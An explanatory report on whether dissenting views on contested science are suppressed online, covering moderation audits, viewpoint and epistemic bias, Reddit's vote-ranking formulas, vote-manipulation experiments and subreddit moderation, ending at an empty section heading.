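# Are dissenting views on contested science suppressed online? Voting, moderation, search ranking and AI answers

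## What it means for a platform to suppress a view

Many people now encounter scientific claims in social media posts, search results and chatbot answers. These services sort far more material than anyone could read, so most people never see most of it. People with minority views on scientific questions often say that the sorting works against them, and that companies, moderators or other users hide a view because they dislike it. The complaint grew louder during the COVID-19 pandemic, when large platforms wrote rules against health misinformation and applied them to working scientists as well as the general public.

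In the strict sense, suppressing a view means treating a post worse because of the position it takes. Complaints of suppression are hard to judge because other events can look the same to someone whose post has vanished. A moderator may have enforced a rule of conduct, such as a ban on insults, or ranking software may have placed more popular or better-made posts above it. A platform can also give readers a false picture of the science without anyone having singled out a view, but that is a separate fault and needs a separate test.

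### What can happen to one post

In March 2021 a Twitter user asked Martin Kulldorff, then a professor at Harvard Medical School, whether everyone needed a COVID-19 vaccine. Kulldorff had spent 20 years researching infectious diseases and helping to build the US system that monitors vaccine safety. He answered that the vaccines mattered for some high-risk people, but that children and people who had already had the infection did not need them. Twitter labelled the tweet misleading and added a link to health officials' reasons for recommending the vaccine to most people. Kulldorff says in the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Did the Battle Against ‘Misinformation’ Go Too Far?* (2024) that Twitter also limited retweets and likes. Reason's *Under Government Pressure, Twitter Suppressed Truthful Speech About COVID-19* reports that the journalist David Zweig found internal Twitter emails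 in which a moderator called the claim false information. Zweig thought the claim merely differed from the guidance of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and that it matched vaccine policy in numerous other countries.

Twitter labeled Kulldorff's tweet and limited its spread. Other things can happen to a post like his, and different people are responsible for each.

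A view can be lost before anyone else is involved, because an author who expects to be outnumbered or attacked may never write the post. Researchers call this self-silencing. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026), a study of X (formerly Twitter), cites earlier work in which people who felt watched shared less and censored themselves. But its own finding, that engagement with risky posts did not rise when likers' identities were hidden, suggests that privacy may not prevent self-silencing.

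Once the post is up, someone can remove it. On large platforms, software usually flags posts and human reviewers decide whether to remove them, under rules the company writes. On a forum that its members run, a volunteer moderator decides. A government can influence these decisions indirectly by issuing the advice that a rule refers to. Twitter's COVID-19 policy covered statements contrary to "guidance from authoritative sources of global and local public health information", as quoted in Reason's *Twitter Quits the Biden Administration's Ham-Handed Crusade Against COVID-19 ‘Misinformation’*. Health agencies therefore in effect determined which statements broke the rule, and Twitter's staff enforced it.

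A label adds a warning to a post but leaves it in place. Company staff can attach labels, or users can, as on X, where they write and rate corrections through Community Notes. People disagree about whether labels suppress anything. In *The Many Lies of Andrew Lowenthal*, DiResta, a party to the dispute over pandemic moderation, argues that labels are the platform's own counterspeech, not censorship. That seems right when the platform only adds a label, since readers can still see both the post and the reply. But the argument does not cover a tweet whose likes and retweets the company has also restricted.

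Demotion means showing a post to fewer people without removing it, and people call it shadowbanning when nobody tells the author. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) lists four kinds, taken from earlier work by Risius and Blasiak. In a ghost ban, only the author can see the post. A search ban keeps the post out of search results, and a search suggestion ban keeps it out of the suggestions that appear as a user types. Downtiering lowers its place in the feed. The company applies these limits through software, and Twitter kept hidden limits of this general sort on some accounts.

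Users can also make a post less visible. On Reddit, a network of discussion forums, they vote comments down, and a comment with a low enough score collapses to a line that readers must click to open. A post can also be less visible without anyone acting against it, if ranking software places other posts above it, whether because of the software's design or because readers clicked on those posts more.

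The newest way for a view to disappear online is to be left out of an AI-written answer. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) describes how these answers are usually produced. The system turns the user's question into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with the numbers for stored documents, and retrieves the closest matches. It then filters out the less relevant ones, and a language model writes an answer from the rest. A dissenting page can be dropped at retrieval or filtering, or the model can receive the page and leave its argument out of the answer. In ordinary search results, a reader can at least scroll down to a low-ranked page.

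### Open disputes and settled findings

How much suppression matters for science depends on the kind of disagreement a post belongs to. Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* (2024), uses "scientific dissent" for any disagreement with widely accepted scientific claims, without implying that the dissenter has a good case. The phrase "contested science" is looser still and covers two very different situations. In an open dispute, qualified researchers disagree with one another. When a finding is settled, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that HIV causes AIDS, nearly all specialists accept it, but part of the public and sometimes a few scientists reject it. Miller points out in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021) that consensus does not require unanimity, so a few holdouts do not reopen a question.

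The border between the two is disputed. Miller proposes that dissent no longer serves inquiry if it meets any one of three conditions: it came out of a politically illegitimate process, it would unfairly expose some people to the risks of error, or it rests on standards of evidence outside any workable range. Miller concedes that applying the fairness condition requires already knowing where the danger lies. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS say that the drugs produce the symptoms, so they see treating patients as the unfair risk. Miller would go by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, which is sensible but leaves the decision to whoever judges the experts. Martini and Andreoletti (2021), in *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies*, offer six criteria of their own and test them on statins, the cholesterol drugs.

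Some cases don't fit any such list. Elliott's example is bisphenol A, an ingredient of many plastics. Some commentators see people who doubt that it is harmful at everyday exposures as mouthpieces of the chemical industry, while others think the doubts deserve a hearing. Kulldorff's tweet is closer to the open disputes. His advice was outside the mainstream of his field but in line with policy abroad. The word "need" also combines a prediction of how much a vaccine would help a child with a judgement about how much help is enough. Elliott thinks many of the hard cases involve value judgements of this kind.

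### Viewpoint bias

Viewpoint bias means treating posts that are similar in conduct and quality differently because of the position they take. Testing for it requires comparing what happened to such posts from opposite sides. Comparing each side's totals isn't enough, because the two sides' posts may differ in conduct or quality.

Suppose two camps write 1,000 posts each, and 5% of camp A's posts and 10% of camp B's break a rule against abuse. If moderators remove 80% of the violations in each camp, camp A loses 40 posts and camp B loses 80. Camp B's members can truthfully say that the platform deletes twice as many of their posts, but there is no viewpoint bias, because an abusive post is equally likely to be removed whichever camp it comes from.

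Now change the enforcement rate for one camp.

| | Rule-breaking posts (A / B) | Share of these removed (A / B) | Removals (A / B) | Rule-breaking posts still up (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal enforcement | 50 / 100 | 80% / 80% | 40 / 80 | 10 / 20 |
| Moderators go easy on B | 50 / 100 | 80% / 40% | 40 / 40 | 10 / 60 |
| Equal conduct, moderators go easy on A | 100 / 100 | 40% / 80% | 40 / 80 | 60 / 20 |

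If moderators are lenient toward B, the totals are equal even though the bias against A is large. If both camps behave equally badly and moderators overlook most of A's abuse, the totals are again 40 against 80, the same as under equal enforcement.

An auditor therefore has to see the violations that stayed up, and have people from both camps judge them. The auditor also needs access to the deleted posts. Suppose B had broken the rule only 50 times, and moderators removed 40 of those posts plus 40 harmless ones. The site would still show 10 violations, just as it would if B had broken the rule 90 times and moderators had removed 80 of the offending posts. The auditor could tell these cases apart only by reading the deleted posts. Chance can also produce a gap between the two sides' enforcement rates. With 50 violations on one side and 100 on the other, the rates would have to differ by roughly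 14 percentage points before an auditor could be confident that the gap wasn't due to chance.

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, put the distinction into notation from research on fair algorithms. "Independence" requires equal removal rates overall:

P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

"Separation" requires them only among posts that match on J, the set of reasons that would justify removal:

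P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

They applied both to 84,068 comments under 258 political videos on YouTube. Comments were more likely to disappear under right-leaning videos, so independence failed. Those comments also contained more swearing, and the videos drew more dislikes. Once the researchers matched comments on these and other features, they found no significant difference, and separation held. One weakness of the study is that it classified comments by the leaning of the video, not of the commenter. The same reasoning applies to suspended accounts. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, reports that Twitter suspended 19.6% of a sample of pro-Trump accounts and 4.5% of pro-Biden ones. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news, so the gap is not evidence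 for or against bias.

Sometimes a gap remains after the matching. *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (Shen, Yoder and colleagues, 2018) examined 350,376 posts from a debate group with a conservative minority on Ravelry, a site for knitters. After controlling for the kinds of remark that tended to be moderated, such as snippy exclamations, the researchers found that posts by minority-view members still had 5.7 times the odds of moderation. They call the effect small, with a standardised size of 0.13, and its practical impact negligible. The effect can be small despite the large difference in odds because moderation was rare for everyone. "Negligible" still seems to understate the impact, given how those odds looked to members of the minority.

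The moderators may not have been the source of the bias, either. On Ravelry they judged posts that members had flagged. A majority has more people with a motive to flag the other side's posts than a minority does, so even perfectly fair moderators would produce a biased result.

The result of this test depends on what J includes. Swearing is a matter of conduct, whereas contradicting the health authorities is a matter of position. If an auditor accepts "contradicts the health authorities" as a justifying reason, Twitter passes the test however it treats Kulldorff, because the only posts that match his also contradict the authorities. A rule against contradicting the authorities is inherently biased against some viewpoints, but that alone doesn't make it a bad rule, because the authorities may be right.

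### Epistemic bias and false balance

Epistemic bias is a systematic gap between what a system shows and the state of the evidence or of expert opinion. Researchers can test for it by establishing that state from systematic reviews or a survey of specialists, then measuring what readers see, preferably giving more weight to items that appear more prominently.

A system can pass one test and fail the other. In the earlier example of two camps under equal enforcement, 960 of A's posts and 920 of B's are still up after the removals. If 95% of specialists side with A and only 5% with B, this even-handed moderation still leaves B's view making up 49% of what readers find. To make the page match expert opinion, moderators would have to delete about 870 more of B's posts, nearly all of them harmless, which would be blatant viewpoint bias.

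Journalists call the even-handed version of this failure false balance, which means presenting a well-supported position and a poorly supported one as equally credible. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that it diverged from the science because reporters followed the professional norm of giving both sides.

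Presenting contrarian views alongside the consensus misleads readers about how far experts agree. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp found that reading contrarian views on climate change lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read the consensus view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. Telling readers where the weight of evidence lay reversed this effect. Numbers helped less in an earlier experiment by Koehler, in which everyone saw how many experts held each view. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people who also read comments from experts on both sides were about a third less likely to perceive a consensus than those who saw only the count. Numbers alone may therefore be too weak to correct the false impression, even though a plain statement about the evidence can.

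The epistemic test is much easier to apply to a settled finding than to an open dispute, because the benchmark for an open dispute is itself in question. Elliott cites scholars who use "manufactured consensus" to mean claiming agreement while reasonable opposing views exist. He also reports a complaint that journalists, after years of criticism for false balance on climate, stuck too long to a supposed consensus about the origins of COVID-19.

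### Why outsiders misjudge suppression

People notice what happens to their own posts. Shen and colleagues found that most Ravelry users whom moderators had sanctioned accepted that they had broken a rule, but objected that similar posts by others had gone unpunished. Users in that position can't see every restriction placed on the other side, and there usually are some. Instagram restricted the account of Cochrane, a mainstream organisation that reviews medical evidence, and lifted the restriction weeks later, and *Viral Suppression* found no public explanation. In 2022 Twitter put misleading-content notices on accurate tweets about COVID-19 research and then withdrew them, as Truth or Fiction (2022) recorded.

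Careless labelling can also look like bias. During the 2020 US election, supporters of Donald Trump reposted one of his tweets word for word, most of them within the same ten minutes. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* shows that Twitter labelled several of the copies and missed others. The copies all expressed the same view, so viewpoint cannot explain the difference, but a user whose copy was labelled had no way to know that.

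Users have even less evidence of demotion, because platforms typically reduce a post's visibility without telling the author or the viewer, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026). People therefore infer it from their posts' metrics. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which 44% of users who believed they had been shadowbanned pointed to a drop in engagement.

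Ibrahim and Girmay's own study shows that even professionals can get that inference badly wrong. The study is about politics, but the method would be the same for science. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 TikTok accounts every hour for most of April 2026, on topics that included Israel and Palestine. When they pooled all the hourly readings, the gap in views per follower between the two sides of that conflict had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, which would ordinarily count as overwhelming evidence. But hourly readings of the same video are nearly identical. When the researchers compared accounts instead, the gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.81). They also shuffled the political labels at random, so that no real effect could exist, and pooling still produced a significant result 95% of the time.

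The sides also differed in ways unrelated to stance. The typical pro-Palestinian account posted mostly in Arabic and had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli account, which lowers views per follower. Its videos entered the data within an hour of posting, while the typical pro-Israeli video was already five days old and had had time to collect views.

These findings do not rule out suppression by TikTok. With 25 accounts on the Israel–Palestine topic, the study could rule out only a large effect, roughly one in which an account from the favoured side would reach more people than one from the other side in three out of four pairings. Audits of removals and labels have similar limits. Jiang and colleagues complain that outside researchers cannot access deleted posts, and *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) could not separate fact-checkers' bias from real differences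 in how often each party says false things, because nobody knows the full set of false claims. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that researchers would need the platform's own logs to tell whether low reach came from demotion by the algorithm or from a lack of audience interest.

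## Reddit's votes: how they order a discussion and what downvotes do

Reddit's sorting is easier to examine than TikTok's because readers can usually see the score on a post or comment, and for years the company published the code that turned votes into positions on the page. Reddit has many thousands of forums, called subreddits, each with its own subject and moderators. Members submit posts, comment on them and reply to one another. Every registered user can vote once, up or down, on each post and comment.

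Those votes measure opinion within one community, not among experts. The dissenter is whoever disagrees with most voters, so in a subreddit of vaccine sceptics it could be an immunologist defending the scientific consensus.

### How votes order posts

A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The order that Reddit calls "hot" combines this score with the time of posting. The programmer Evan Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, sets out the version in use that year:

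hot = sign(s) × log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + t / 45,000

Here s is the score, sign(s) is +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the score is positive, zero or negative, and t is the number of seconds between a fixed date in December 2005 and the moment of posting. A post does not lose points as it ages under this formula, but newer posts start with a larger t and push it down. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the score to stay level with one that is 12.5 hours newer.

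Because of the logarithm, early votes raise a post far more than late ones. The nine votes that take its score from 1 to 10 lift it as much as the ninety that take it from 10 to 100.

For dissenting posts, the sign of the score matters most. If 10,000 people vote on a post and 55% like it, its score is 1,000 and it ranks as if it had been posted 37.5 hours later. If 45% like it, its score is −1,000 and it ranks as if it had been posted 37.5 hours earlier. This ten-point difference in opinion moves the post by more than three days, when most Reddit posts are stale within one. Older copies of the code also multiplied the time term by the sign, so a new post dropped below almost everything else in its subreddit as soon as downvotes outnumbered upvotes. Reddit had changed this by the time Miller wrote.

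A divisive post can still rank well if just over half its votes are upvotes. Miller objects that the formula ignores the proportion of upvotes and so favours posts that attract many votes, even when many of them are negative. A post with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes ranks above one of the same age with 600 and 400, though a larger share of voters liked the second. Comments, by contrast, are ranked almost entirely by their proportion of upvotes.

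### The "best" order for comments

In October 2009 Reddit introduced a new comment order called "best". Sorting by raw score had favoured early comments, which had longer to collect votes, and left good late ones at the bottom, where few people saw them. Sorting by percentage of upvotes would favour comments with few votes, ranking one with two upvotes and no downvotes above one with 100 upvotes and one downvote. Some months earlier, Evan Miller's *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (2009) had proposed a way around both problems, using a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927.

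The idea is to treat the votes so far as a sample, as in an opinion poll. If every reader voted, some true share of them would approve of the comment. The formula gives a cautious estimate of that share, the lower end of a confidence interval:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, n is the number of votes, p is the proportion that are upvotes, and z sets the degree of caution. Miller suggested z = 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. The bound is far below p when there are few votes and gets closer to p as more come in.

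A comment with 30 upvotes and 70 downvotes has p = 0.3 and n = 100, so z²/2n is 0.019 and the square-root term is 0.092. The numerator is 0.3 + 0.019 − 0.092 = 0.227, and dividing it by 1.038 gives a score of 0.22. For a bland comment with three upvotes and no downvotes, p = 1 and the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²), or 3/6.84. That gives a score of 0.44, so the bland comment ranks above the other one.

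Reddit used a smaller z, which makes the formula less cautious about comments with few votes. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) lists the value as about 1.28.

| Comment | Upvotes / downvotes | Score at z = 1.96 | Score at z = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 70 / 30 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Bland remark | 3 / 0 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Minority view, many more voters | 300 / 700 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
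| Minority view | 30 / 70 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Remark with a single upvote | 1 / 0 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

At Reddit's own setting, the comment with 30 upvotes and 70 downvotes ranks below a remark with one upvote. More readers would hardly help, because the comment's score cannot exceed 0.30 while 30% of voters approve. A good argument doesn't help either if people vote by agreement. Even if the comment were so well argued that 23 of its 70 opponents upvoted it, giving it 53 upvotes and 47 downvotes, it would score 0.43 at z = 1.96, still slightly below the bland remark.

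The formula treats all positions alike, so any viewpoint bias here comes from the voters. Reddit discourages people from downvoting anything except spam, off-topic posts and the like, and most votes on the site are upvotes, so not every dissenter will face 70% disapproval. But there is evidence that voters divide into camps. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) looked at who had voted for whom on four news sites with similar voting buttons. Voters fell most clearly into two groups on comments that split them evenly, with members of each group upvoting each other and downvoting the other side. This pattern is consistent with voting by allegiance, though the researchers didn't check what the comments said.

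Reddit may also collapse a comment that has more downvotes than upvotes, depending on the reader's settings, according to Pew Research Center. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reported that Reddit at the time showed only the top 200 comments by default, though popular posts often drew thousands. Reddit ranks each comment only against other replies to the same parent, so a dissenter who replies to a popular comment gets a much better spot than one who starts a new thread that sinks, and any good reply to a buried comment is buried with it.

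### Karma

Votes also affect a user's ability to post. Upvotes and downvotes from anywhere on the site raise or lower a user's karma, a running reputation score. Many subreddits refuse posts from accounts below a minimum karma, and Reddit can make users with low karma in a subreddit wait several minutes between comments. An established user with thousands of points can lose some over an unpopular opinion and keep posting, but a newcomer whose first few comments contradict the prevailing view may find it hard to reply.

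Downvotes in one subreddit also hurt a user's reputation in others. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of how Reddit users talk about guns, treats this as a barrier to talking with the other side, because people who post in an opposing community risk a reputation that also counts in their own. Reddit does limit how many downvotes a post can receive, to guard against mass downvoting.

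### What is known of today's ranking

These formulas are all old. Reddit stopped publishing its main code in 2017, and nobody outside the company can say how much of it is still in use. Reddit announced, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, that the "Best" order in its mobile home feed would use machine learning to tailor posts to each user. (The "Best" order for comments is a different system.) More recent job advertisements suggest that Reddit has extended machine-learning ranking beyond the home feed. Its *Senior Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Ranking Platform* advertisement lists subreddit feeds and search among the products that use this ranking, and its *Machine Learning Engineer* advertisement describes work to personalise "posts and comments for each user". If comment order now varies from reader to reader, a dissenter can't tell how visible a comment is just by looking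 at the thread.

The best outside evidence concerns r/popular, a feed of trending posts that looks the same to everyone. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed a random 10,000 of them. Recent activity kept posts near the top. Doubling the votes a post had received in the past ten minutes was associated with 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, and doubling its total comments with 92% higher odds. The researchers also matched posts that were similar in age, rank and earlier activity, and concluded that a burst of comments pushes a post upward. A higher position in turn drew more comments, about 8% more for a climb of one place.

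An argument counts as activity, which might give a contested post an advantage on the feed. The proportion of upvotes made little difference to how long posts lasted there, but the typical post had about 93% upvotes, so this result can't show how the software would treat a post that half the voters disliked. Such posts seem rarely to reach the feed.

### What one early vote can do

Early votes affect who sees a comment, so they may also affect how later readers vote. To test this, researchers have to cast early votes at random. Otherwise, good comments would attract both early and late upvotes, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the early votes from the effect of the comment's quality.

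In a 2013 study of about 100,000 comments on a social news site resembling Reddit, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how a comment's first vote affects later ones. They gave some comments a fake upvote and some a fake downvote as soon as they appeared, and left others alone. The fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote and raised final scores by 25% on average. Other users offset the fake downvotes with extra upvotes, so those comments finished with about the score they would have had anyway.

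The result from Reddit is less reassuring for dissenters. Between September 2013 and January 2014, Glenski and Weninger ran a program that picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and, after a random delay of up to an hour, upvoted it, downvoted it or did nothing. Four days later they recorded the score and subtracted their own vote. They did the same with the newest comment on whichever post was rising fastest.

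| | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik, Aral and Taylor: comments | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Glenski and Weninger: 93,019 posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger: 96,486 comments | No significant rise in the average | −37.4% |

A single downvote from a stranger who hadn't read the comment lowered the average comment's final score by more than a third and its chance of reaching 2,000 points by 46.6%. For posts, an upvote had the larger effect, raising the chance of reaching 2,000 points by 24.6%.

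Ranking is the most likely reason for the disagreement. *Meta*, a discussion of the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, notes that comments on the site they used were not ranked by popularity. A downvoted comment stayed where it was, and readers who thought the vote unfair could correct it. On Reddit, a downvote also moves the comment down. In a large thread, one vote may be enough to drop it out of the 200 comments that readers see, so the people who would have corrected the vote never see it. Glenski and Weninger suggest this explanation, but they couldn't confirm it because they didn't record each comment's position on the page.

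The 37.4% figure also needs some caution. Most comments on Reddit receive no votes while a few receive thousands, so a few very popular comments can swing the average. When the researchers used tests that such outliers can't distort, the downvote still had an effect overall, but for votes cast 10 or 30 minutes after the comment, one of the two tests detected no effect. I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size, and I would trust the direction more for votes cast in the first few minutes.

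The experiments covered all kinds of subjects, but none tested dissent. Still, the effect would probably hurt dissenters more, because their comments are more likely to start with downvotes and a bad start on Reddit tends to last. If 30% of voters share a commenter's view and everyone votes by agreement, there is a 78% chance that at least two of the first three votes will be downvotes. For a commenter with 70% support, the chance is 22%.

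### What downvotes do to authors

Cheng and colleagues tested whether downvotes discourage people, using 42 million comments written between March 2012 and August 2013 on CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. They looked for pairs of people who had written equally good comments but received opposite verdicts from voters. To measure quality, they trained software to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone. They then paired comments that had almost identical predictions and came from people with similar histories, but whose actual shares of upvotes were in the top quarter for the site in one case and the bottom quarter in the other. CNN alone supplied 35,640 such pairs.

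The researchers followed each commenter's next three comments. Downvoted commenters posted 30% more often than before, upvoted commenters 20% more often, and those who got no votes 15% less often. The quality of the downvoted commenters' writing fell slightly, while upvotes had no consistent effect on quality. Downvoted commenters also cast more downvotes in the following week.

Voters also became harsher towards them. On CNN, the upvote share of an author's later comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points lower than the comments' wording predicted. Cheng and colleagues read this as a bias against the person. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) cites earlier work by Ahn and colleagues that found something similar on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users whose questions drew more downvotes got lower scores on their later ones.

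The measure of quality is a problem for dissenters because the software learned to judge writing from votes. It would have treated words associated with an unpopular position as signs of a bad comment, so an author who responded to downvotes by stating the unpopular view more plainly could have been scored as writing worse. The researchers checked the software against human ratings of 171 comments. Its scores matched those ratings better than the votes did, but explained only a quarter of the variation in them.

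Deolankar, Fong and Sriram studied Reddit itself and reached a more positive conclusion in *The Effect of Downvotes on Content Creation*, published in the Journal of Marketing Research. Dolan (2026) gives the fullest account of their method in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* The researchers followed 17,525 users for 61 days, collecting nearly two million comments from more than 32,000 subreddits, and tracked each comment's score for two weeks.

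People who like to argue both post more and attract more downvotes, so comparing users with many downvotes to users with few would not isolate the effect of the downvotes. The researchers instead relied on how people read numbers. Shoppers feel the difference between $10 and $9 more than that between $11 and $10, because they look mostly at the first digit. Similarly, a user whose karma falls from 101 to 99 should notice the loss more than one whose karma falls from 102 to 100, though both have lost two points. Chance largely determines which user drops below 100, so if the first user then behaves differently from the second, it is probably because they noticed the loss.

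Users who had the more noticeable drop in karma were more likely to post again. They kept posting more until their karma recovered, which suggests that they were repairing their reputations. They continued to comment in the subreddits that had downvoted them and also tried new ones.

The finding about tone comes from a separate comparison, which the University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* describes based on an earlier version of the paper. Software rated how intense each comment's language was on a given topic. The researchers then compared comments whose scores fell from positive to negative with comments by the same user whose scores fell without changing sign. After an intense comment's score turned negative, its author used milder language the next time they wrote about that topic.

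Both studies found that downvotes don't drive people away. Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu, in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, similarly found that users of a restaurant review site stayed longer after negative feedback than after none. Cheng's team and Deolankar's seem to disagree about whether people write better or worse after being downvoted, but they measured different things, and a comment can be milder while also being duller or less well argued. The settings differed too. Deolankar and colleagues think their results should carry over to sites where users have a reputation to protect, and commenters on the news sites may have had less reason to care about theirs.

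Even if the reputation explanation is right, downvotes may still discourage unpopular views, because the quickest way to win back karma is to say something people like. A user who was downvoted about vaccines could then post twice as much, all of it about football, and that would still count as more posting in the study. The finding on tone covers only people who raised the topic again, so it leaves out anyone who dropped it. The researchers ask whether a general drift towards moderate opinions might itself be an echo chamber. They also leave open whether their results hold for heated subjects such as politics and religion, and contested science can be just as heated.

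These studies also don't measure how many people read a comment. An author may stay, post more and soften their tone, as Deolankar and colleagues found, and still have each new comment collapsed or placed below the two-hundredth. Extra comments with 30% approval also go to the bottom. Low placement may even drive authors away when downvotes alone do not. A comment nobody sees gets no votes, and on the news sites, authors who got no votes posted less often and were the most likely to leave. Low placement can also keep a comment from people who never visit Reddit, because AI-written answers draw on highly voted comments.

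### Hiding scores and removing the downvote

Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide the scores on new comments for up to a day, which might reduce any distortion that votes cause. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 34 software and data science subreddits that hid scores with 34 similar ones that didn't, over five and a half months in 2018 and 2019.

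| | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies containing a link, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor-quality replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

When scores were hidden, people were more willing to answer but less willing to write code, perhaps because they would get less credit. The researchers counted words of agreement and disagreement and found no significant change in either, though they had also expected more debate.

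This was a weak test of whether hiding scores protects dissent. The setting hides the scores, but they still affect the order of comments when readers sort by "best". Half of the subreddits that used it hid scores for an hour or less, and about half of all comments arrived after the first hour. "Poor quality" also included any reply with a score of zero or below, so an unpopular but sound answer would have counted as poor. And programmers can often settle a disagreement by running the code, which people arguing about the origins of a virus cannot do.

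*Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting* found that people on Reddit commented less without the button, and that their comments became both less negative and less positive. Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, found that a restaurant review site got fewer but better reviews after it disabled downvotes. Deolankar's team would predict fewer contributions if people post partly to make up for lost points. Neither study shows whether minority views did better, and a site with only upvotes can still bury them by ranking a comment with thirty upvotes below one with seventy.

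Removing votes altogether looks worse. In *Upvotes Downvotes No Votes*, Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff compared political discussion across subreddits and found it more deliberative and civil where people could vote, with or without downvotes. It was most demagogic where there were no votes. The subreddits may have differed in other ways, so voting may not be the cause. Without votes, readers also lose the sorting that votes provide. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg that Glenski and Weninger describe, showing posts in random order produced the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of uninteresting material.

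*Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* proposes less drastic changes, such as hiding downvotes, as YouTube did in 2021, or showing how many of a comment's votes came from active members of the community and how many from outsiders. These changes are meant to make people less afraid of a backlash when they talk to the other side. Deolankar's users carried on after being downvoted, but that doesn't rule out this fear, because all of them had already posted. Someone who read a thread, saw what happened to the last person who disagreed and closed the page would not appear in any of these studies of authors.

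## Removed comments and silent members on Reddit

Readers can still find a comment that votes have pushed far down the page, but they can't read one that a moderator has removed or that a member never posted. Most of the research on removed comments and silent members concerns politics, so it applies only partly to science.

### What moderators can do

Volunteer moderators write and enforce each subreddit's rules. They can remove any of its posts or comments and ban the author from the subreddit. Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues, in *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, put the number of moderators at almost 100,000. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* calls their power to set the bounds of discussion "near-unlimited". Reddit's staff sometimes step in, as when the company banned hundreds of subreddits in 2020, but volunteers make most of the everyday decisions.

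*The Federalists of the Internet?*, a law review article, defends this arrangement by comparing it to a federal system, in which local moderators know what their members consider off topic and communities that disagree can have different rules. Someone whose view is unwelcome in one subreddit can look for another.

Moderators removed a median of 31.9% of submissions across twelve political subreddits in 2022 and 2023, according to *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026). The rate was lowest in r/conspiracy, at 16.0%, and highest in r/changemyview, at 41.5%, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A high removal rate is a poor measure of hostility to dissent, because a forum built for argument may need strict rules to stay usable.

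People often learn little about why their post disappeared, and may not learn that it did. In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024), Justin Huang, who studies moderation at the University of Michigan, says that platforms exercise almost no oversight of how users moderate and should notify users of removals. People who aren't given a reason come up with their own. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which users blamed their unpopular opinions or the moderators' politics, when they may simply have broken a rule.

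Explaining a removal does seem to affect what users do next. Qiu and a coauthor studied about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits, according to the Warrington College of Business. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and wrote posts that got more upvotes, and both effects were stronger when moderators had given a reason. The researchers treat the upvotes as a sign of better quality, but the upvotes could also mean that users had learned which opinions are popular in the subreddit.

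Members sometimes accuse moderators of deleting criticism of themselves. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) collected posts and comments from 100 communities as they appeared and later checked which were gone. In the average community, moderators removed 102 items that didn't mention them for every one that did. The researchers conclude that removals of items mentioning moderators are extremely rare, but the ratio can't show whether moderators are biased against critics. If only one item in 500 mentions the moderators, they would be removing those items about five times as often as others.

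### Whether moderators remove opposing views

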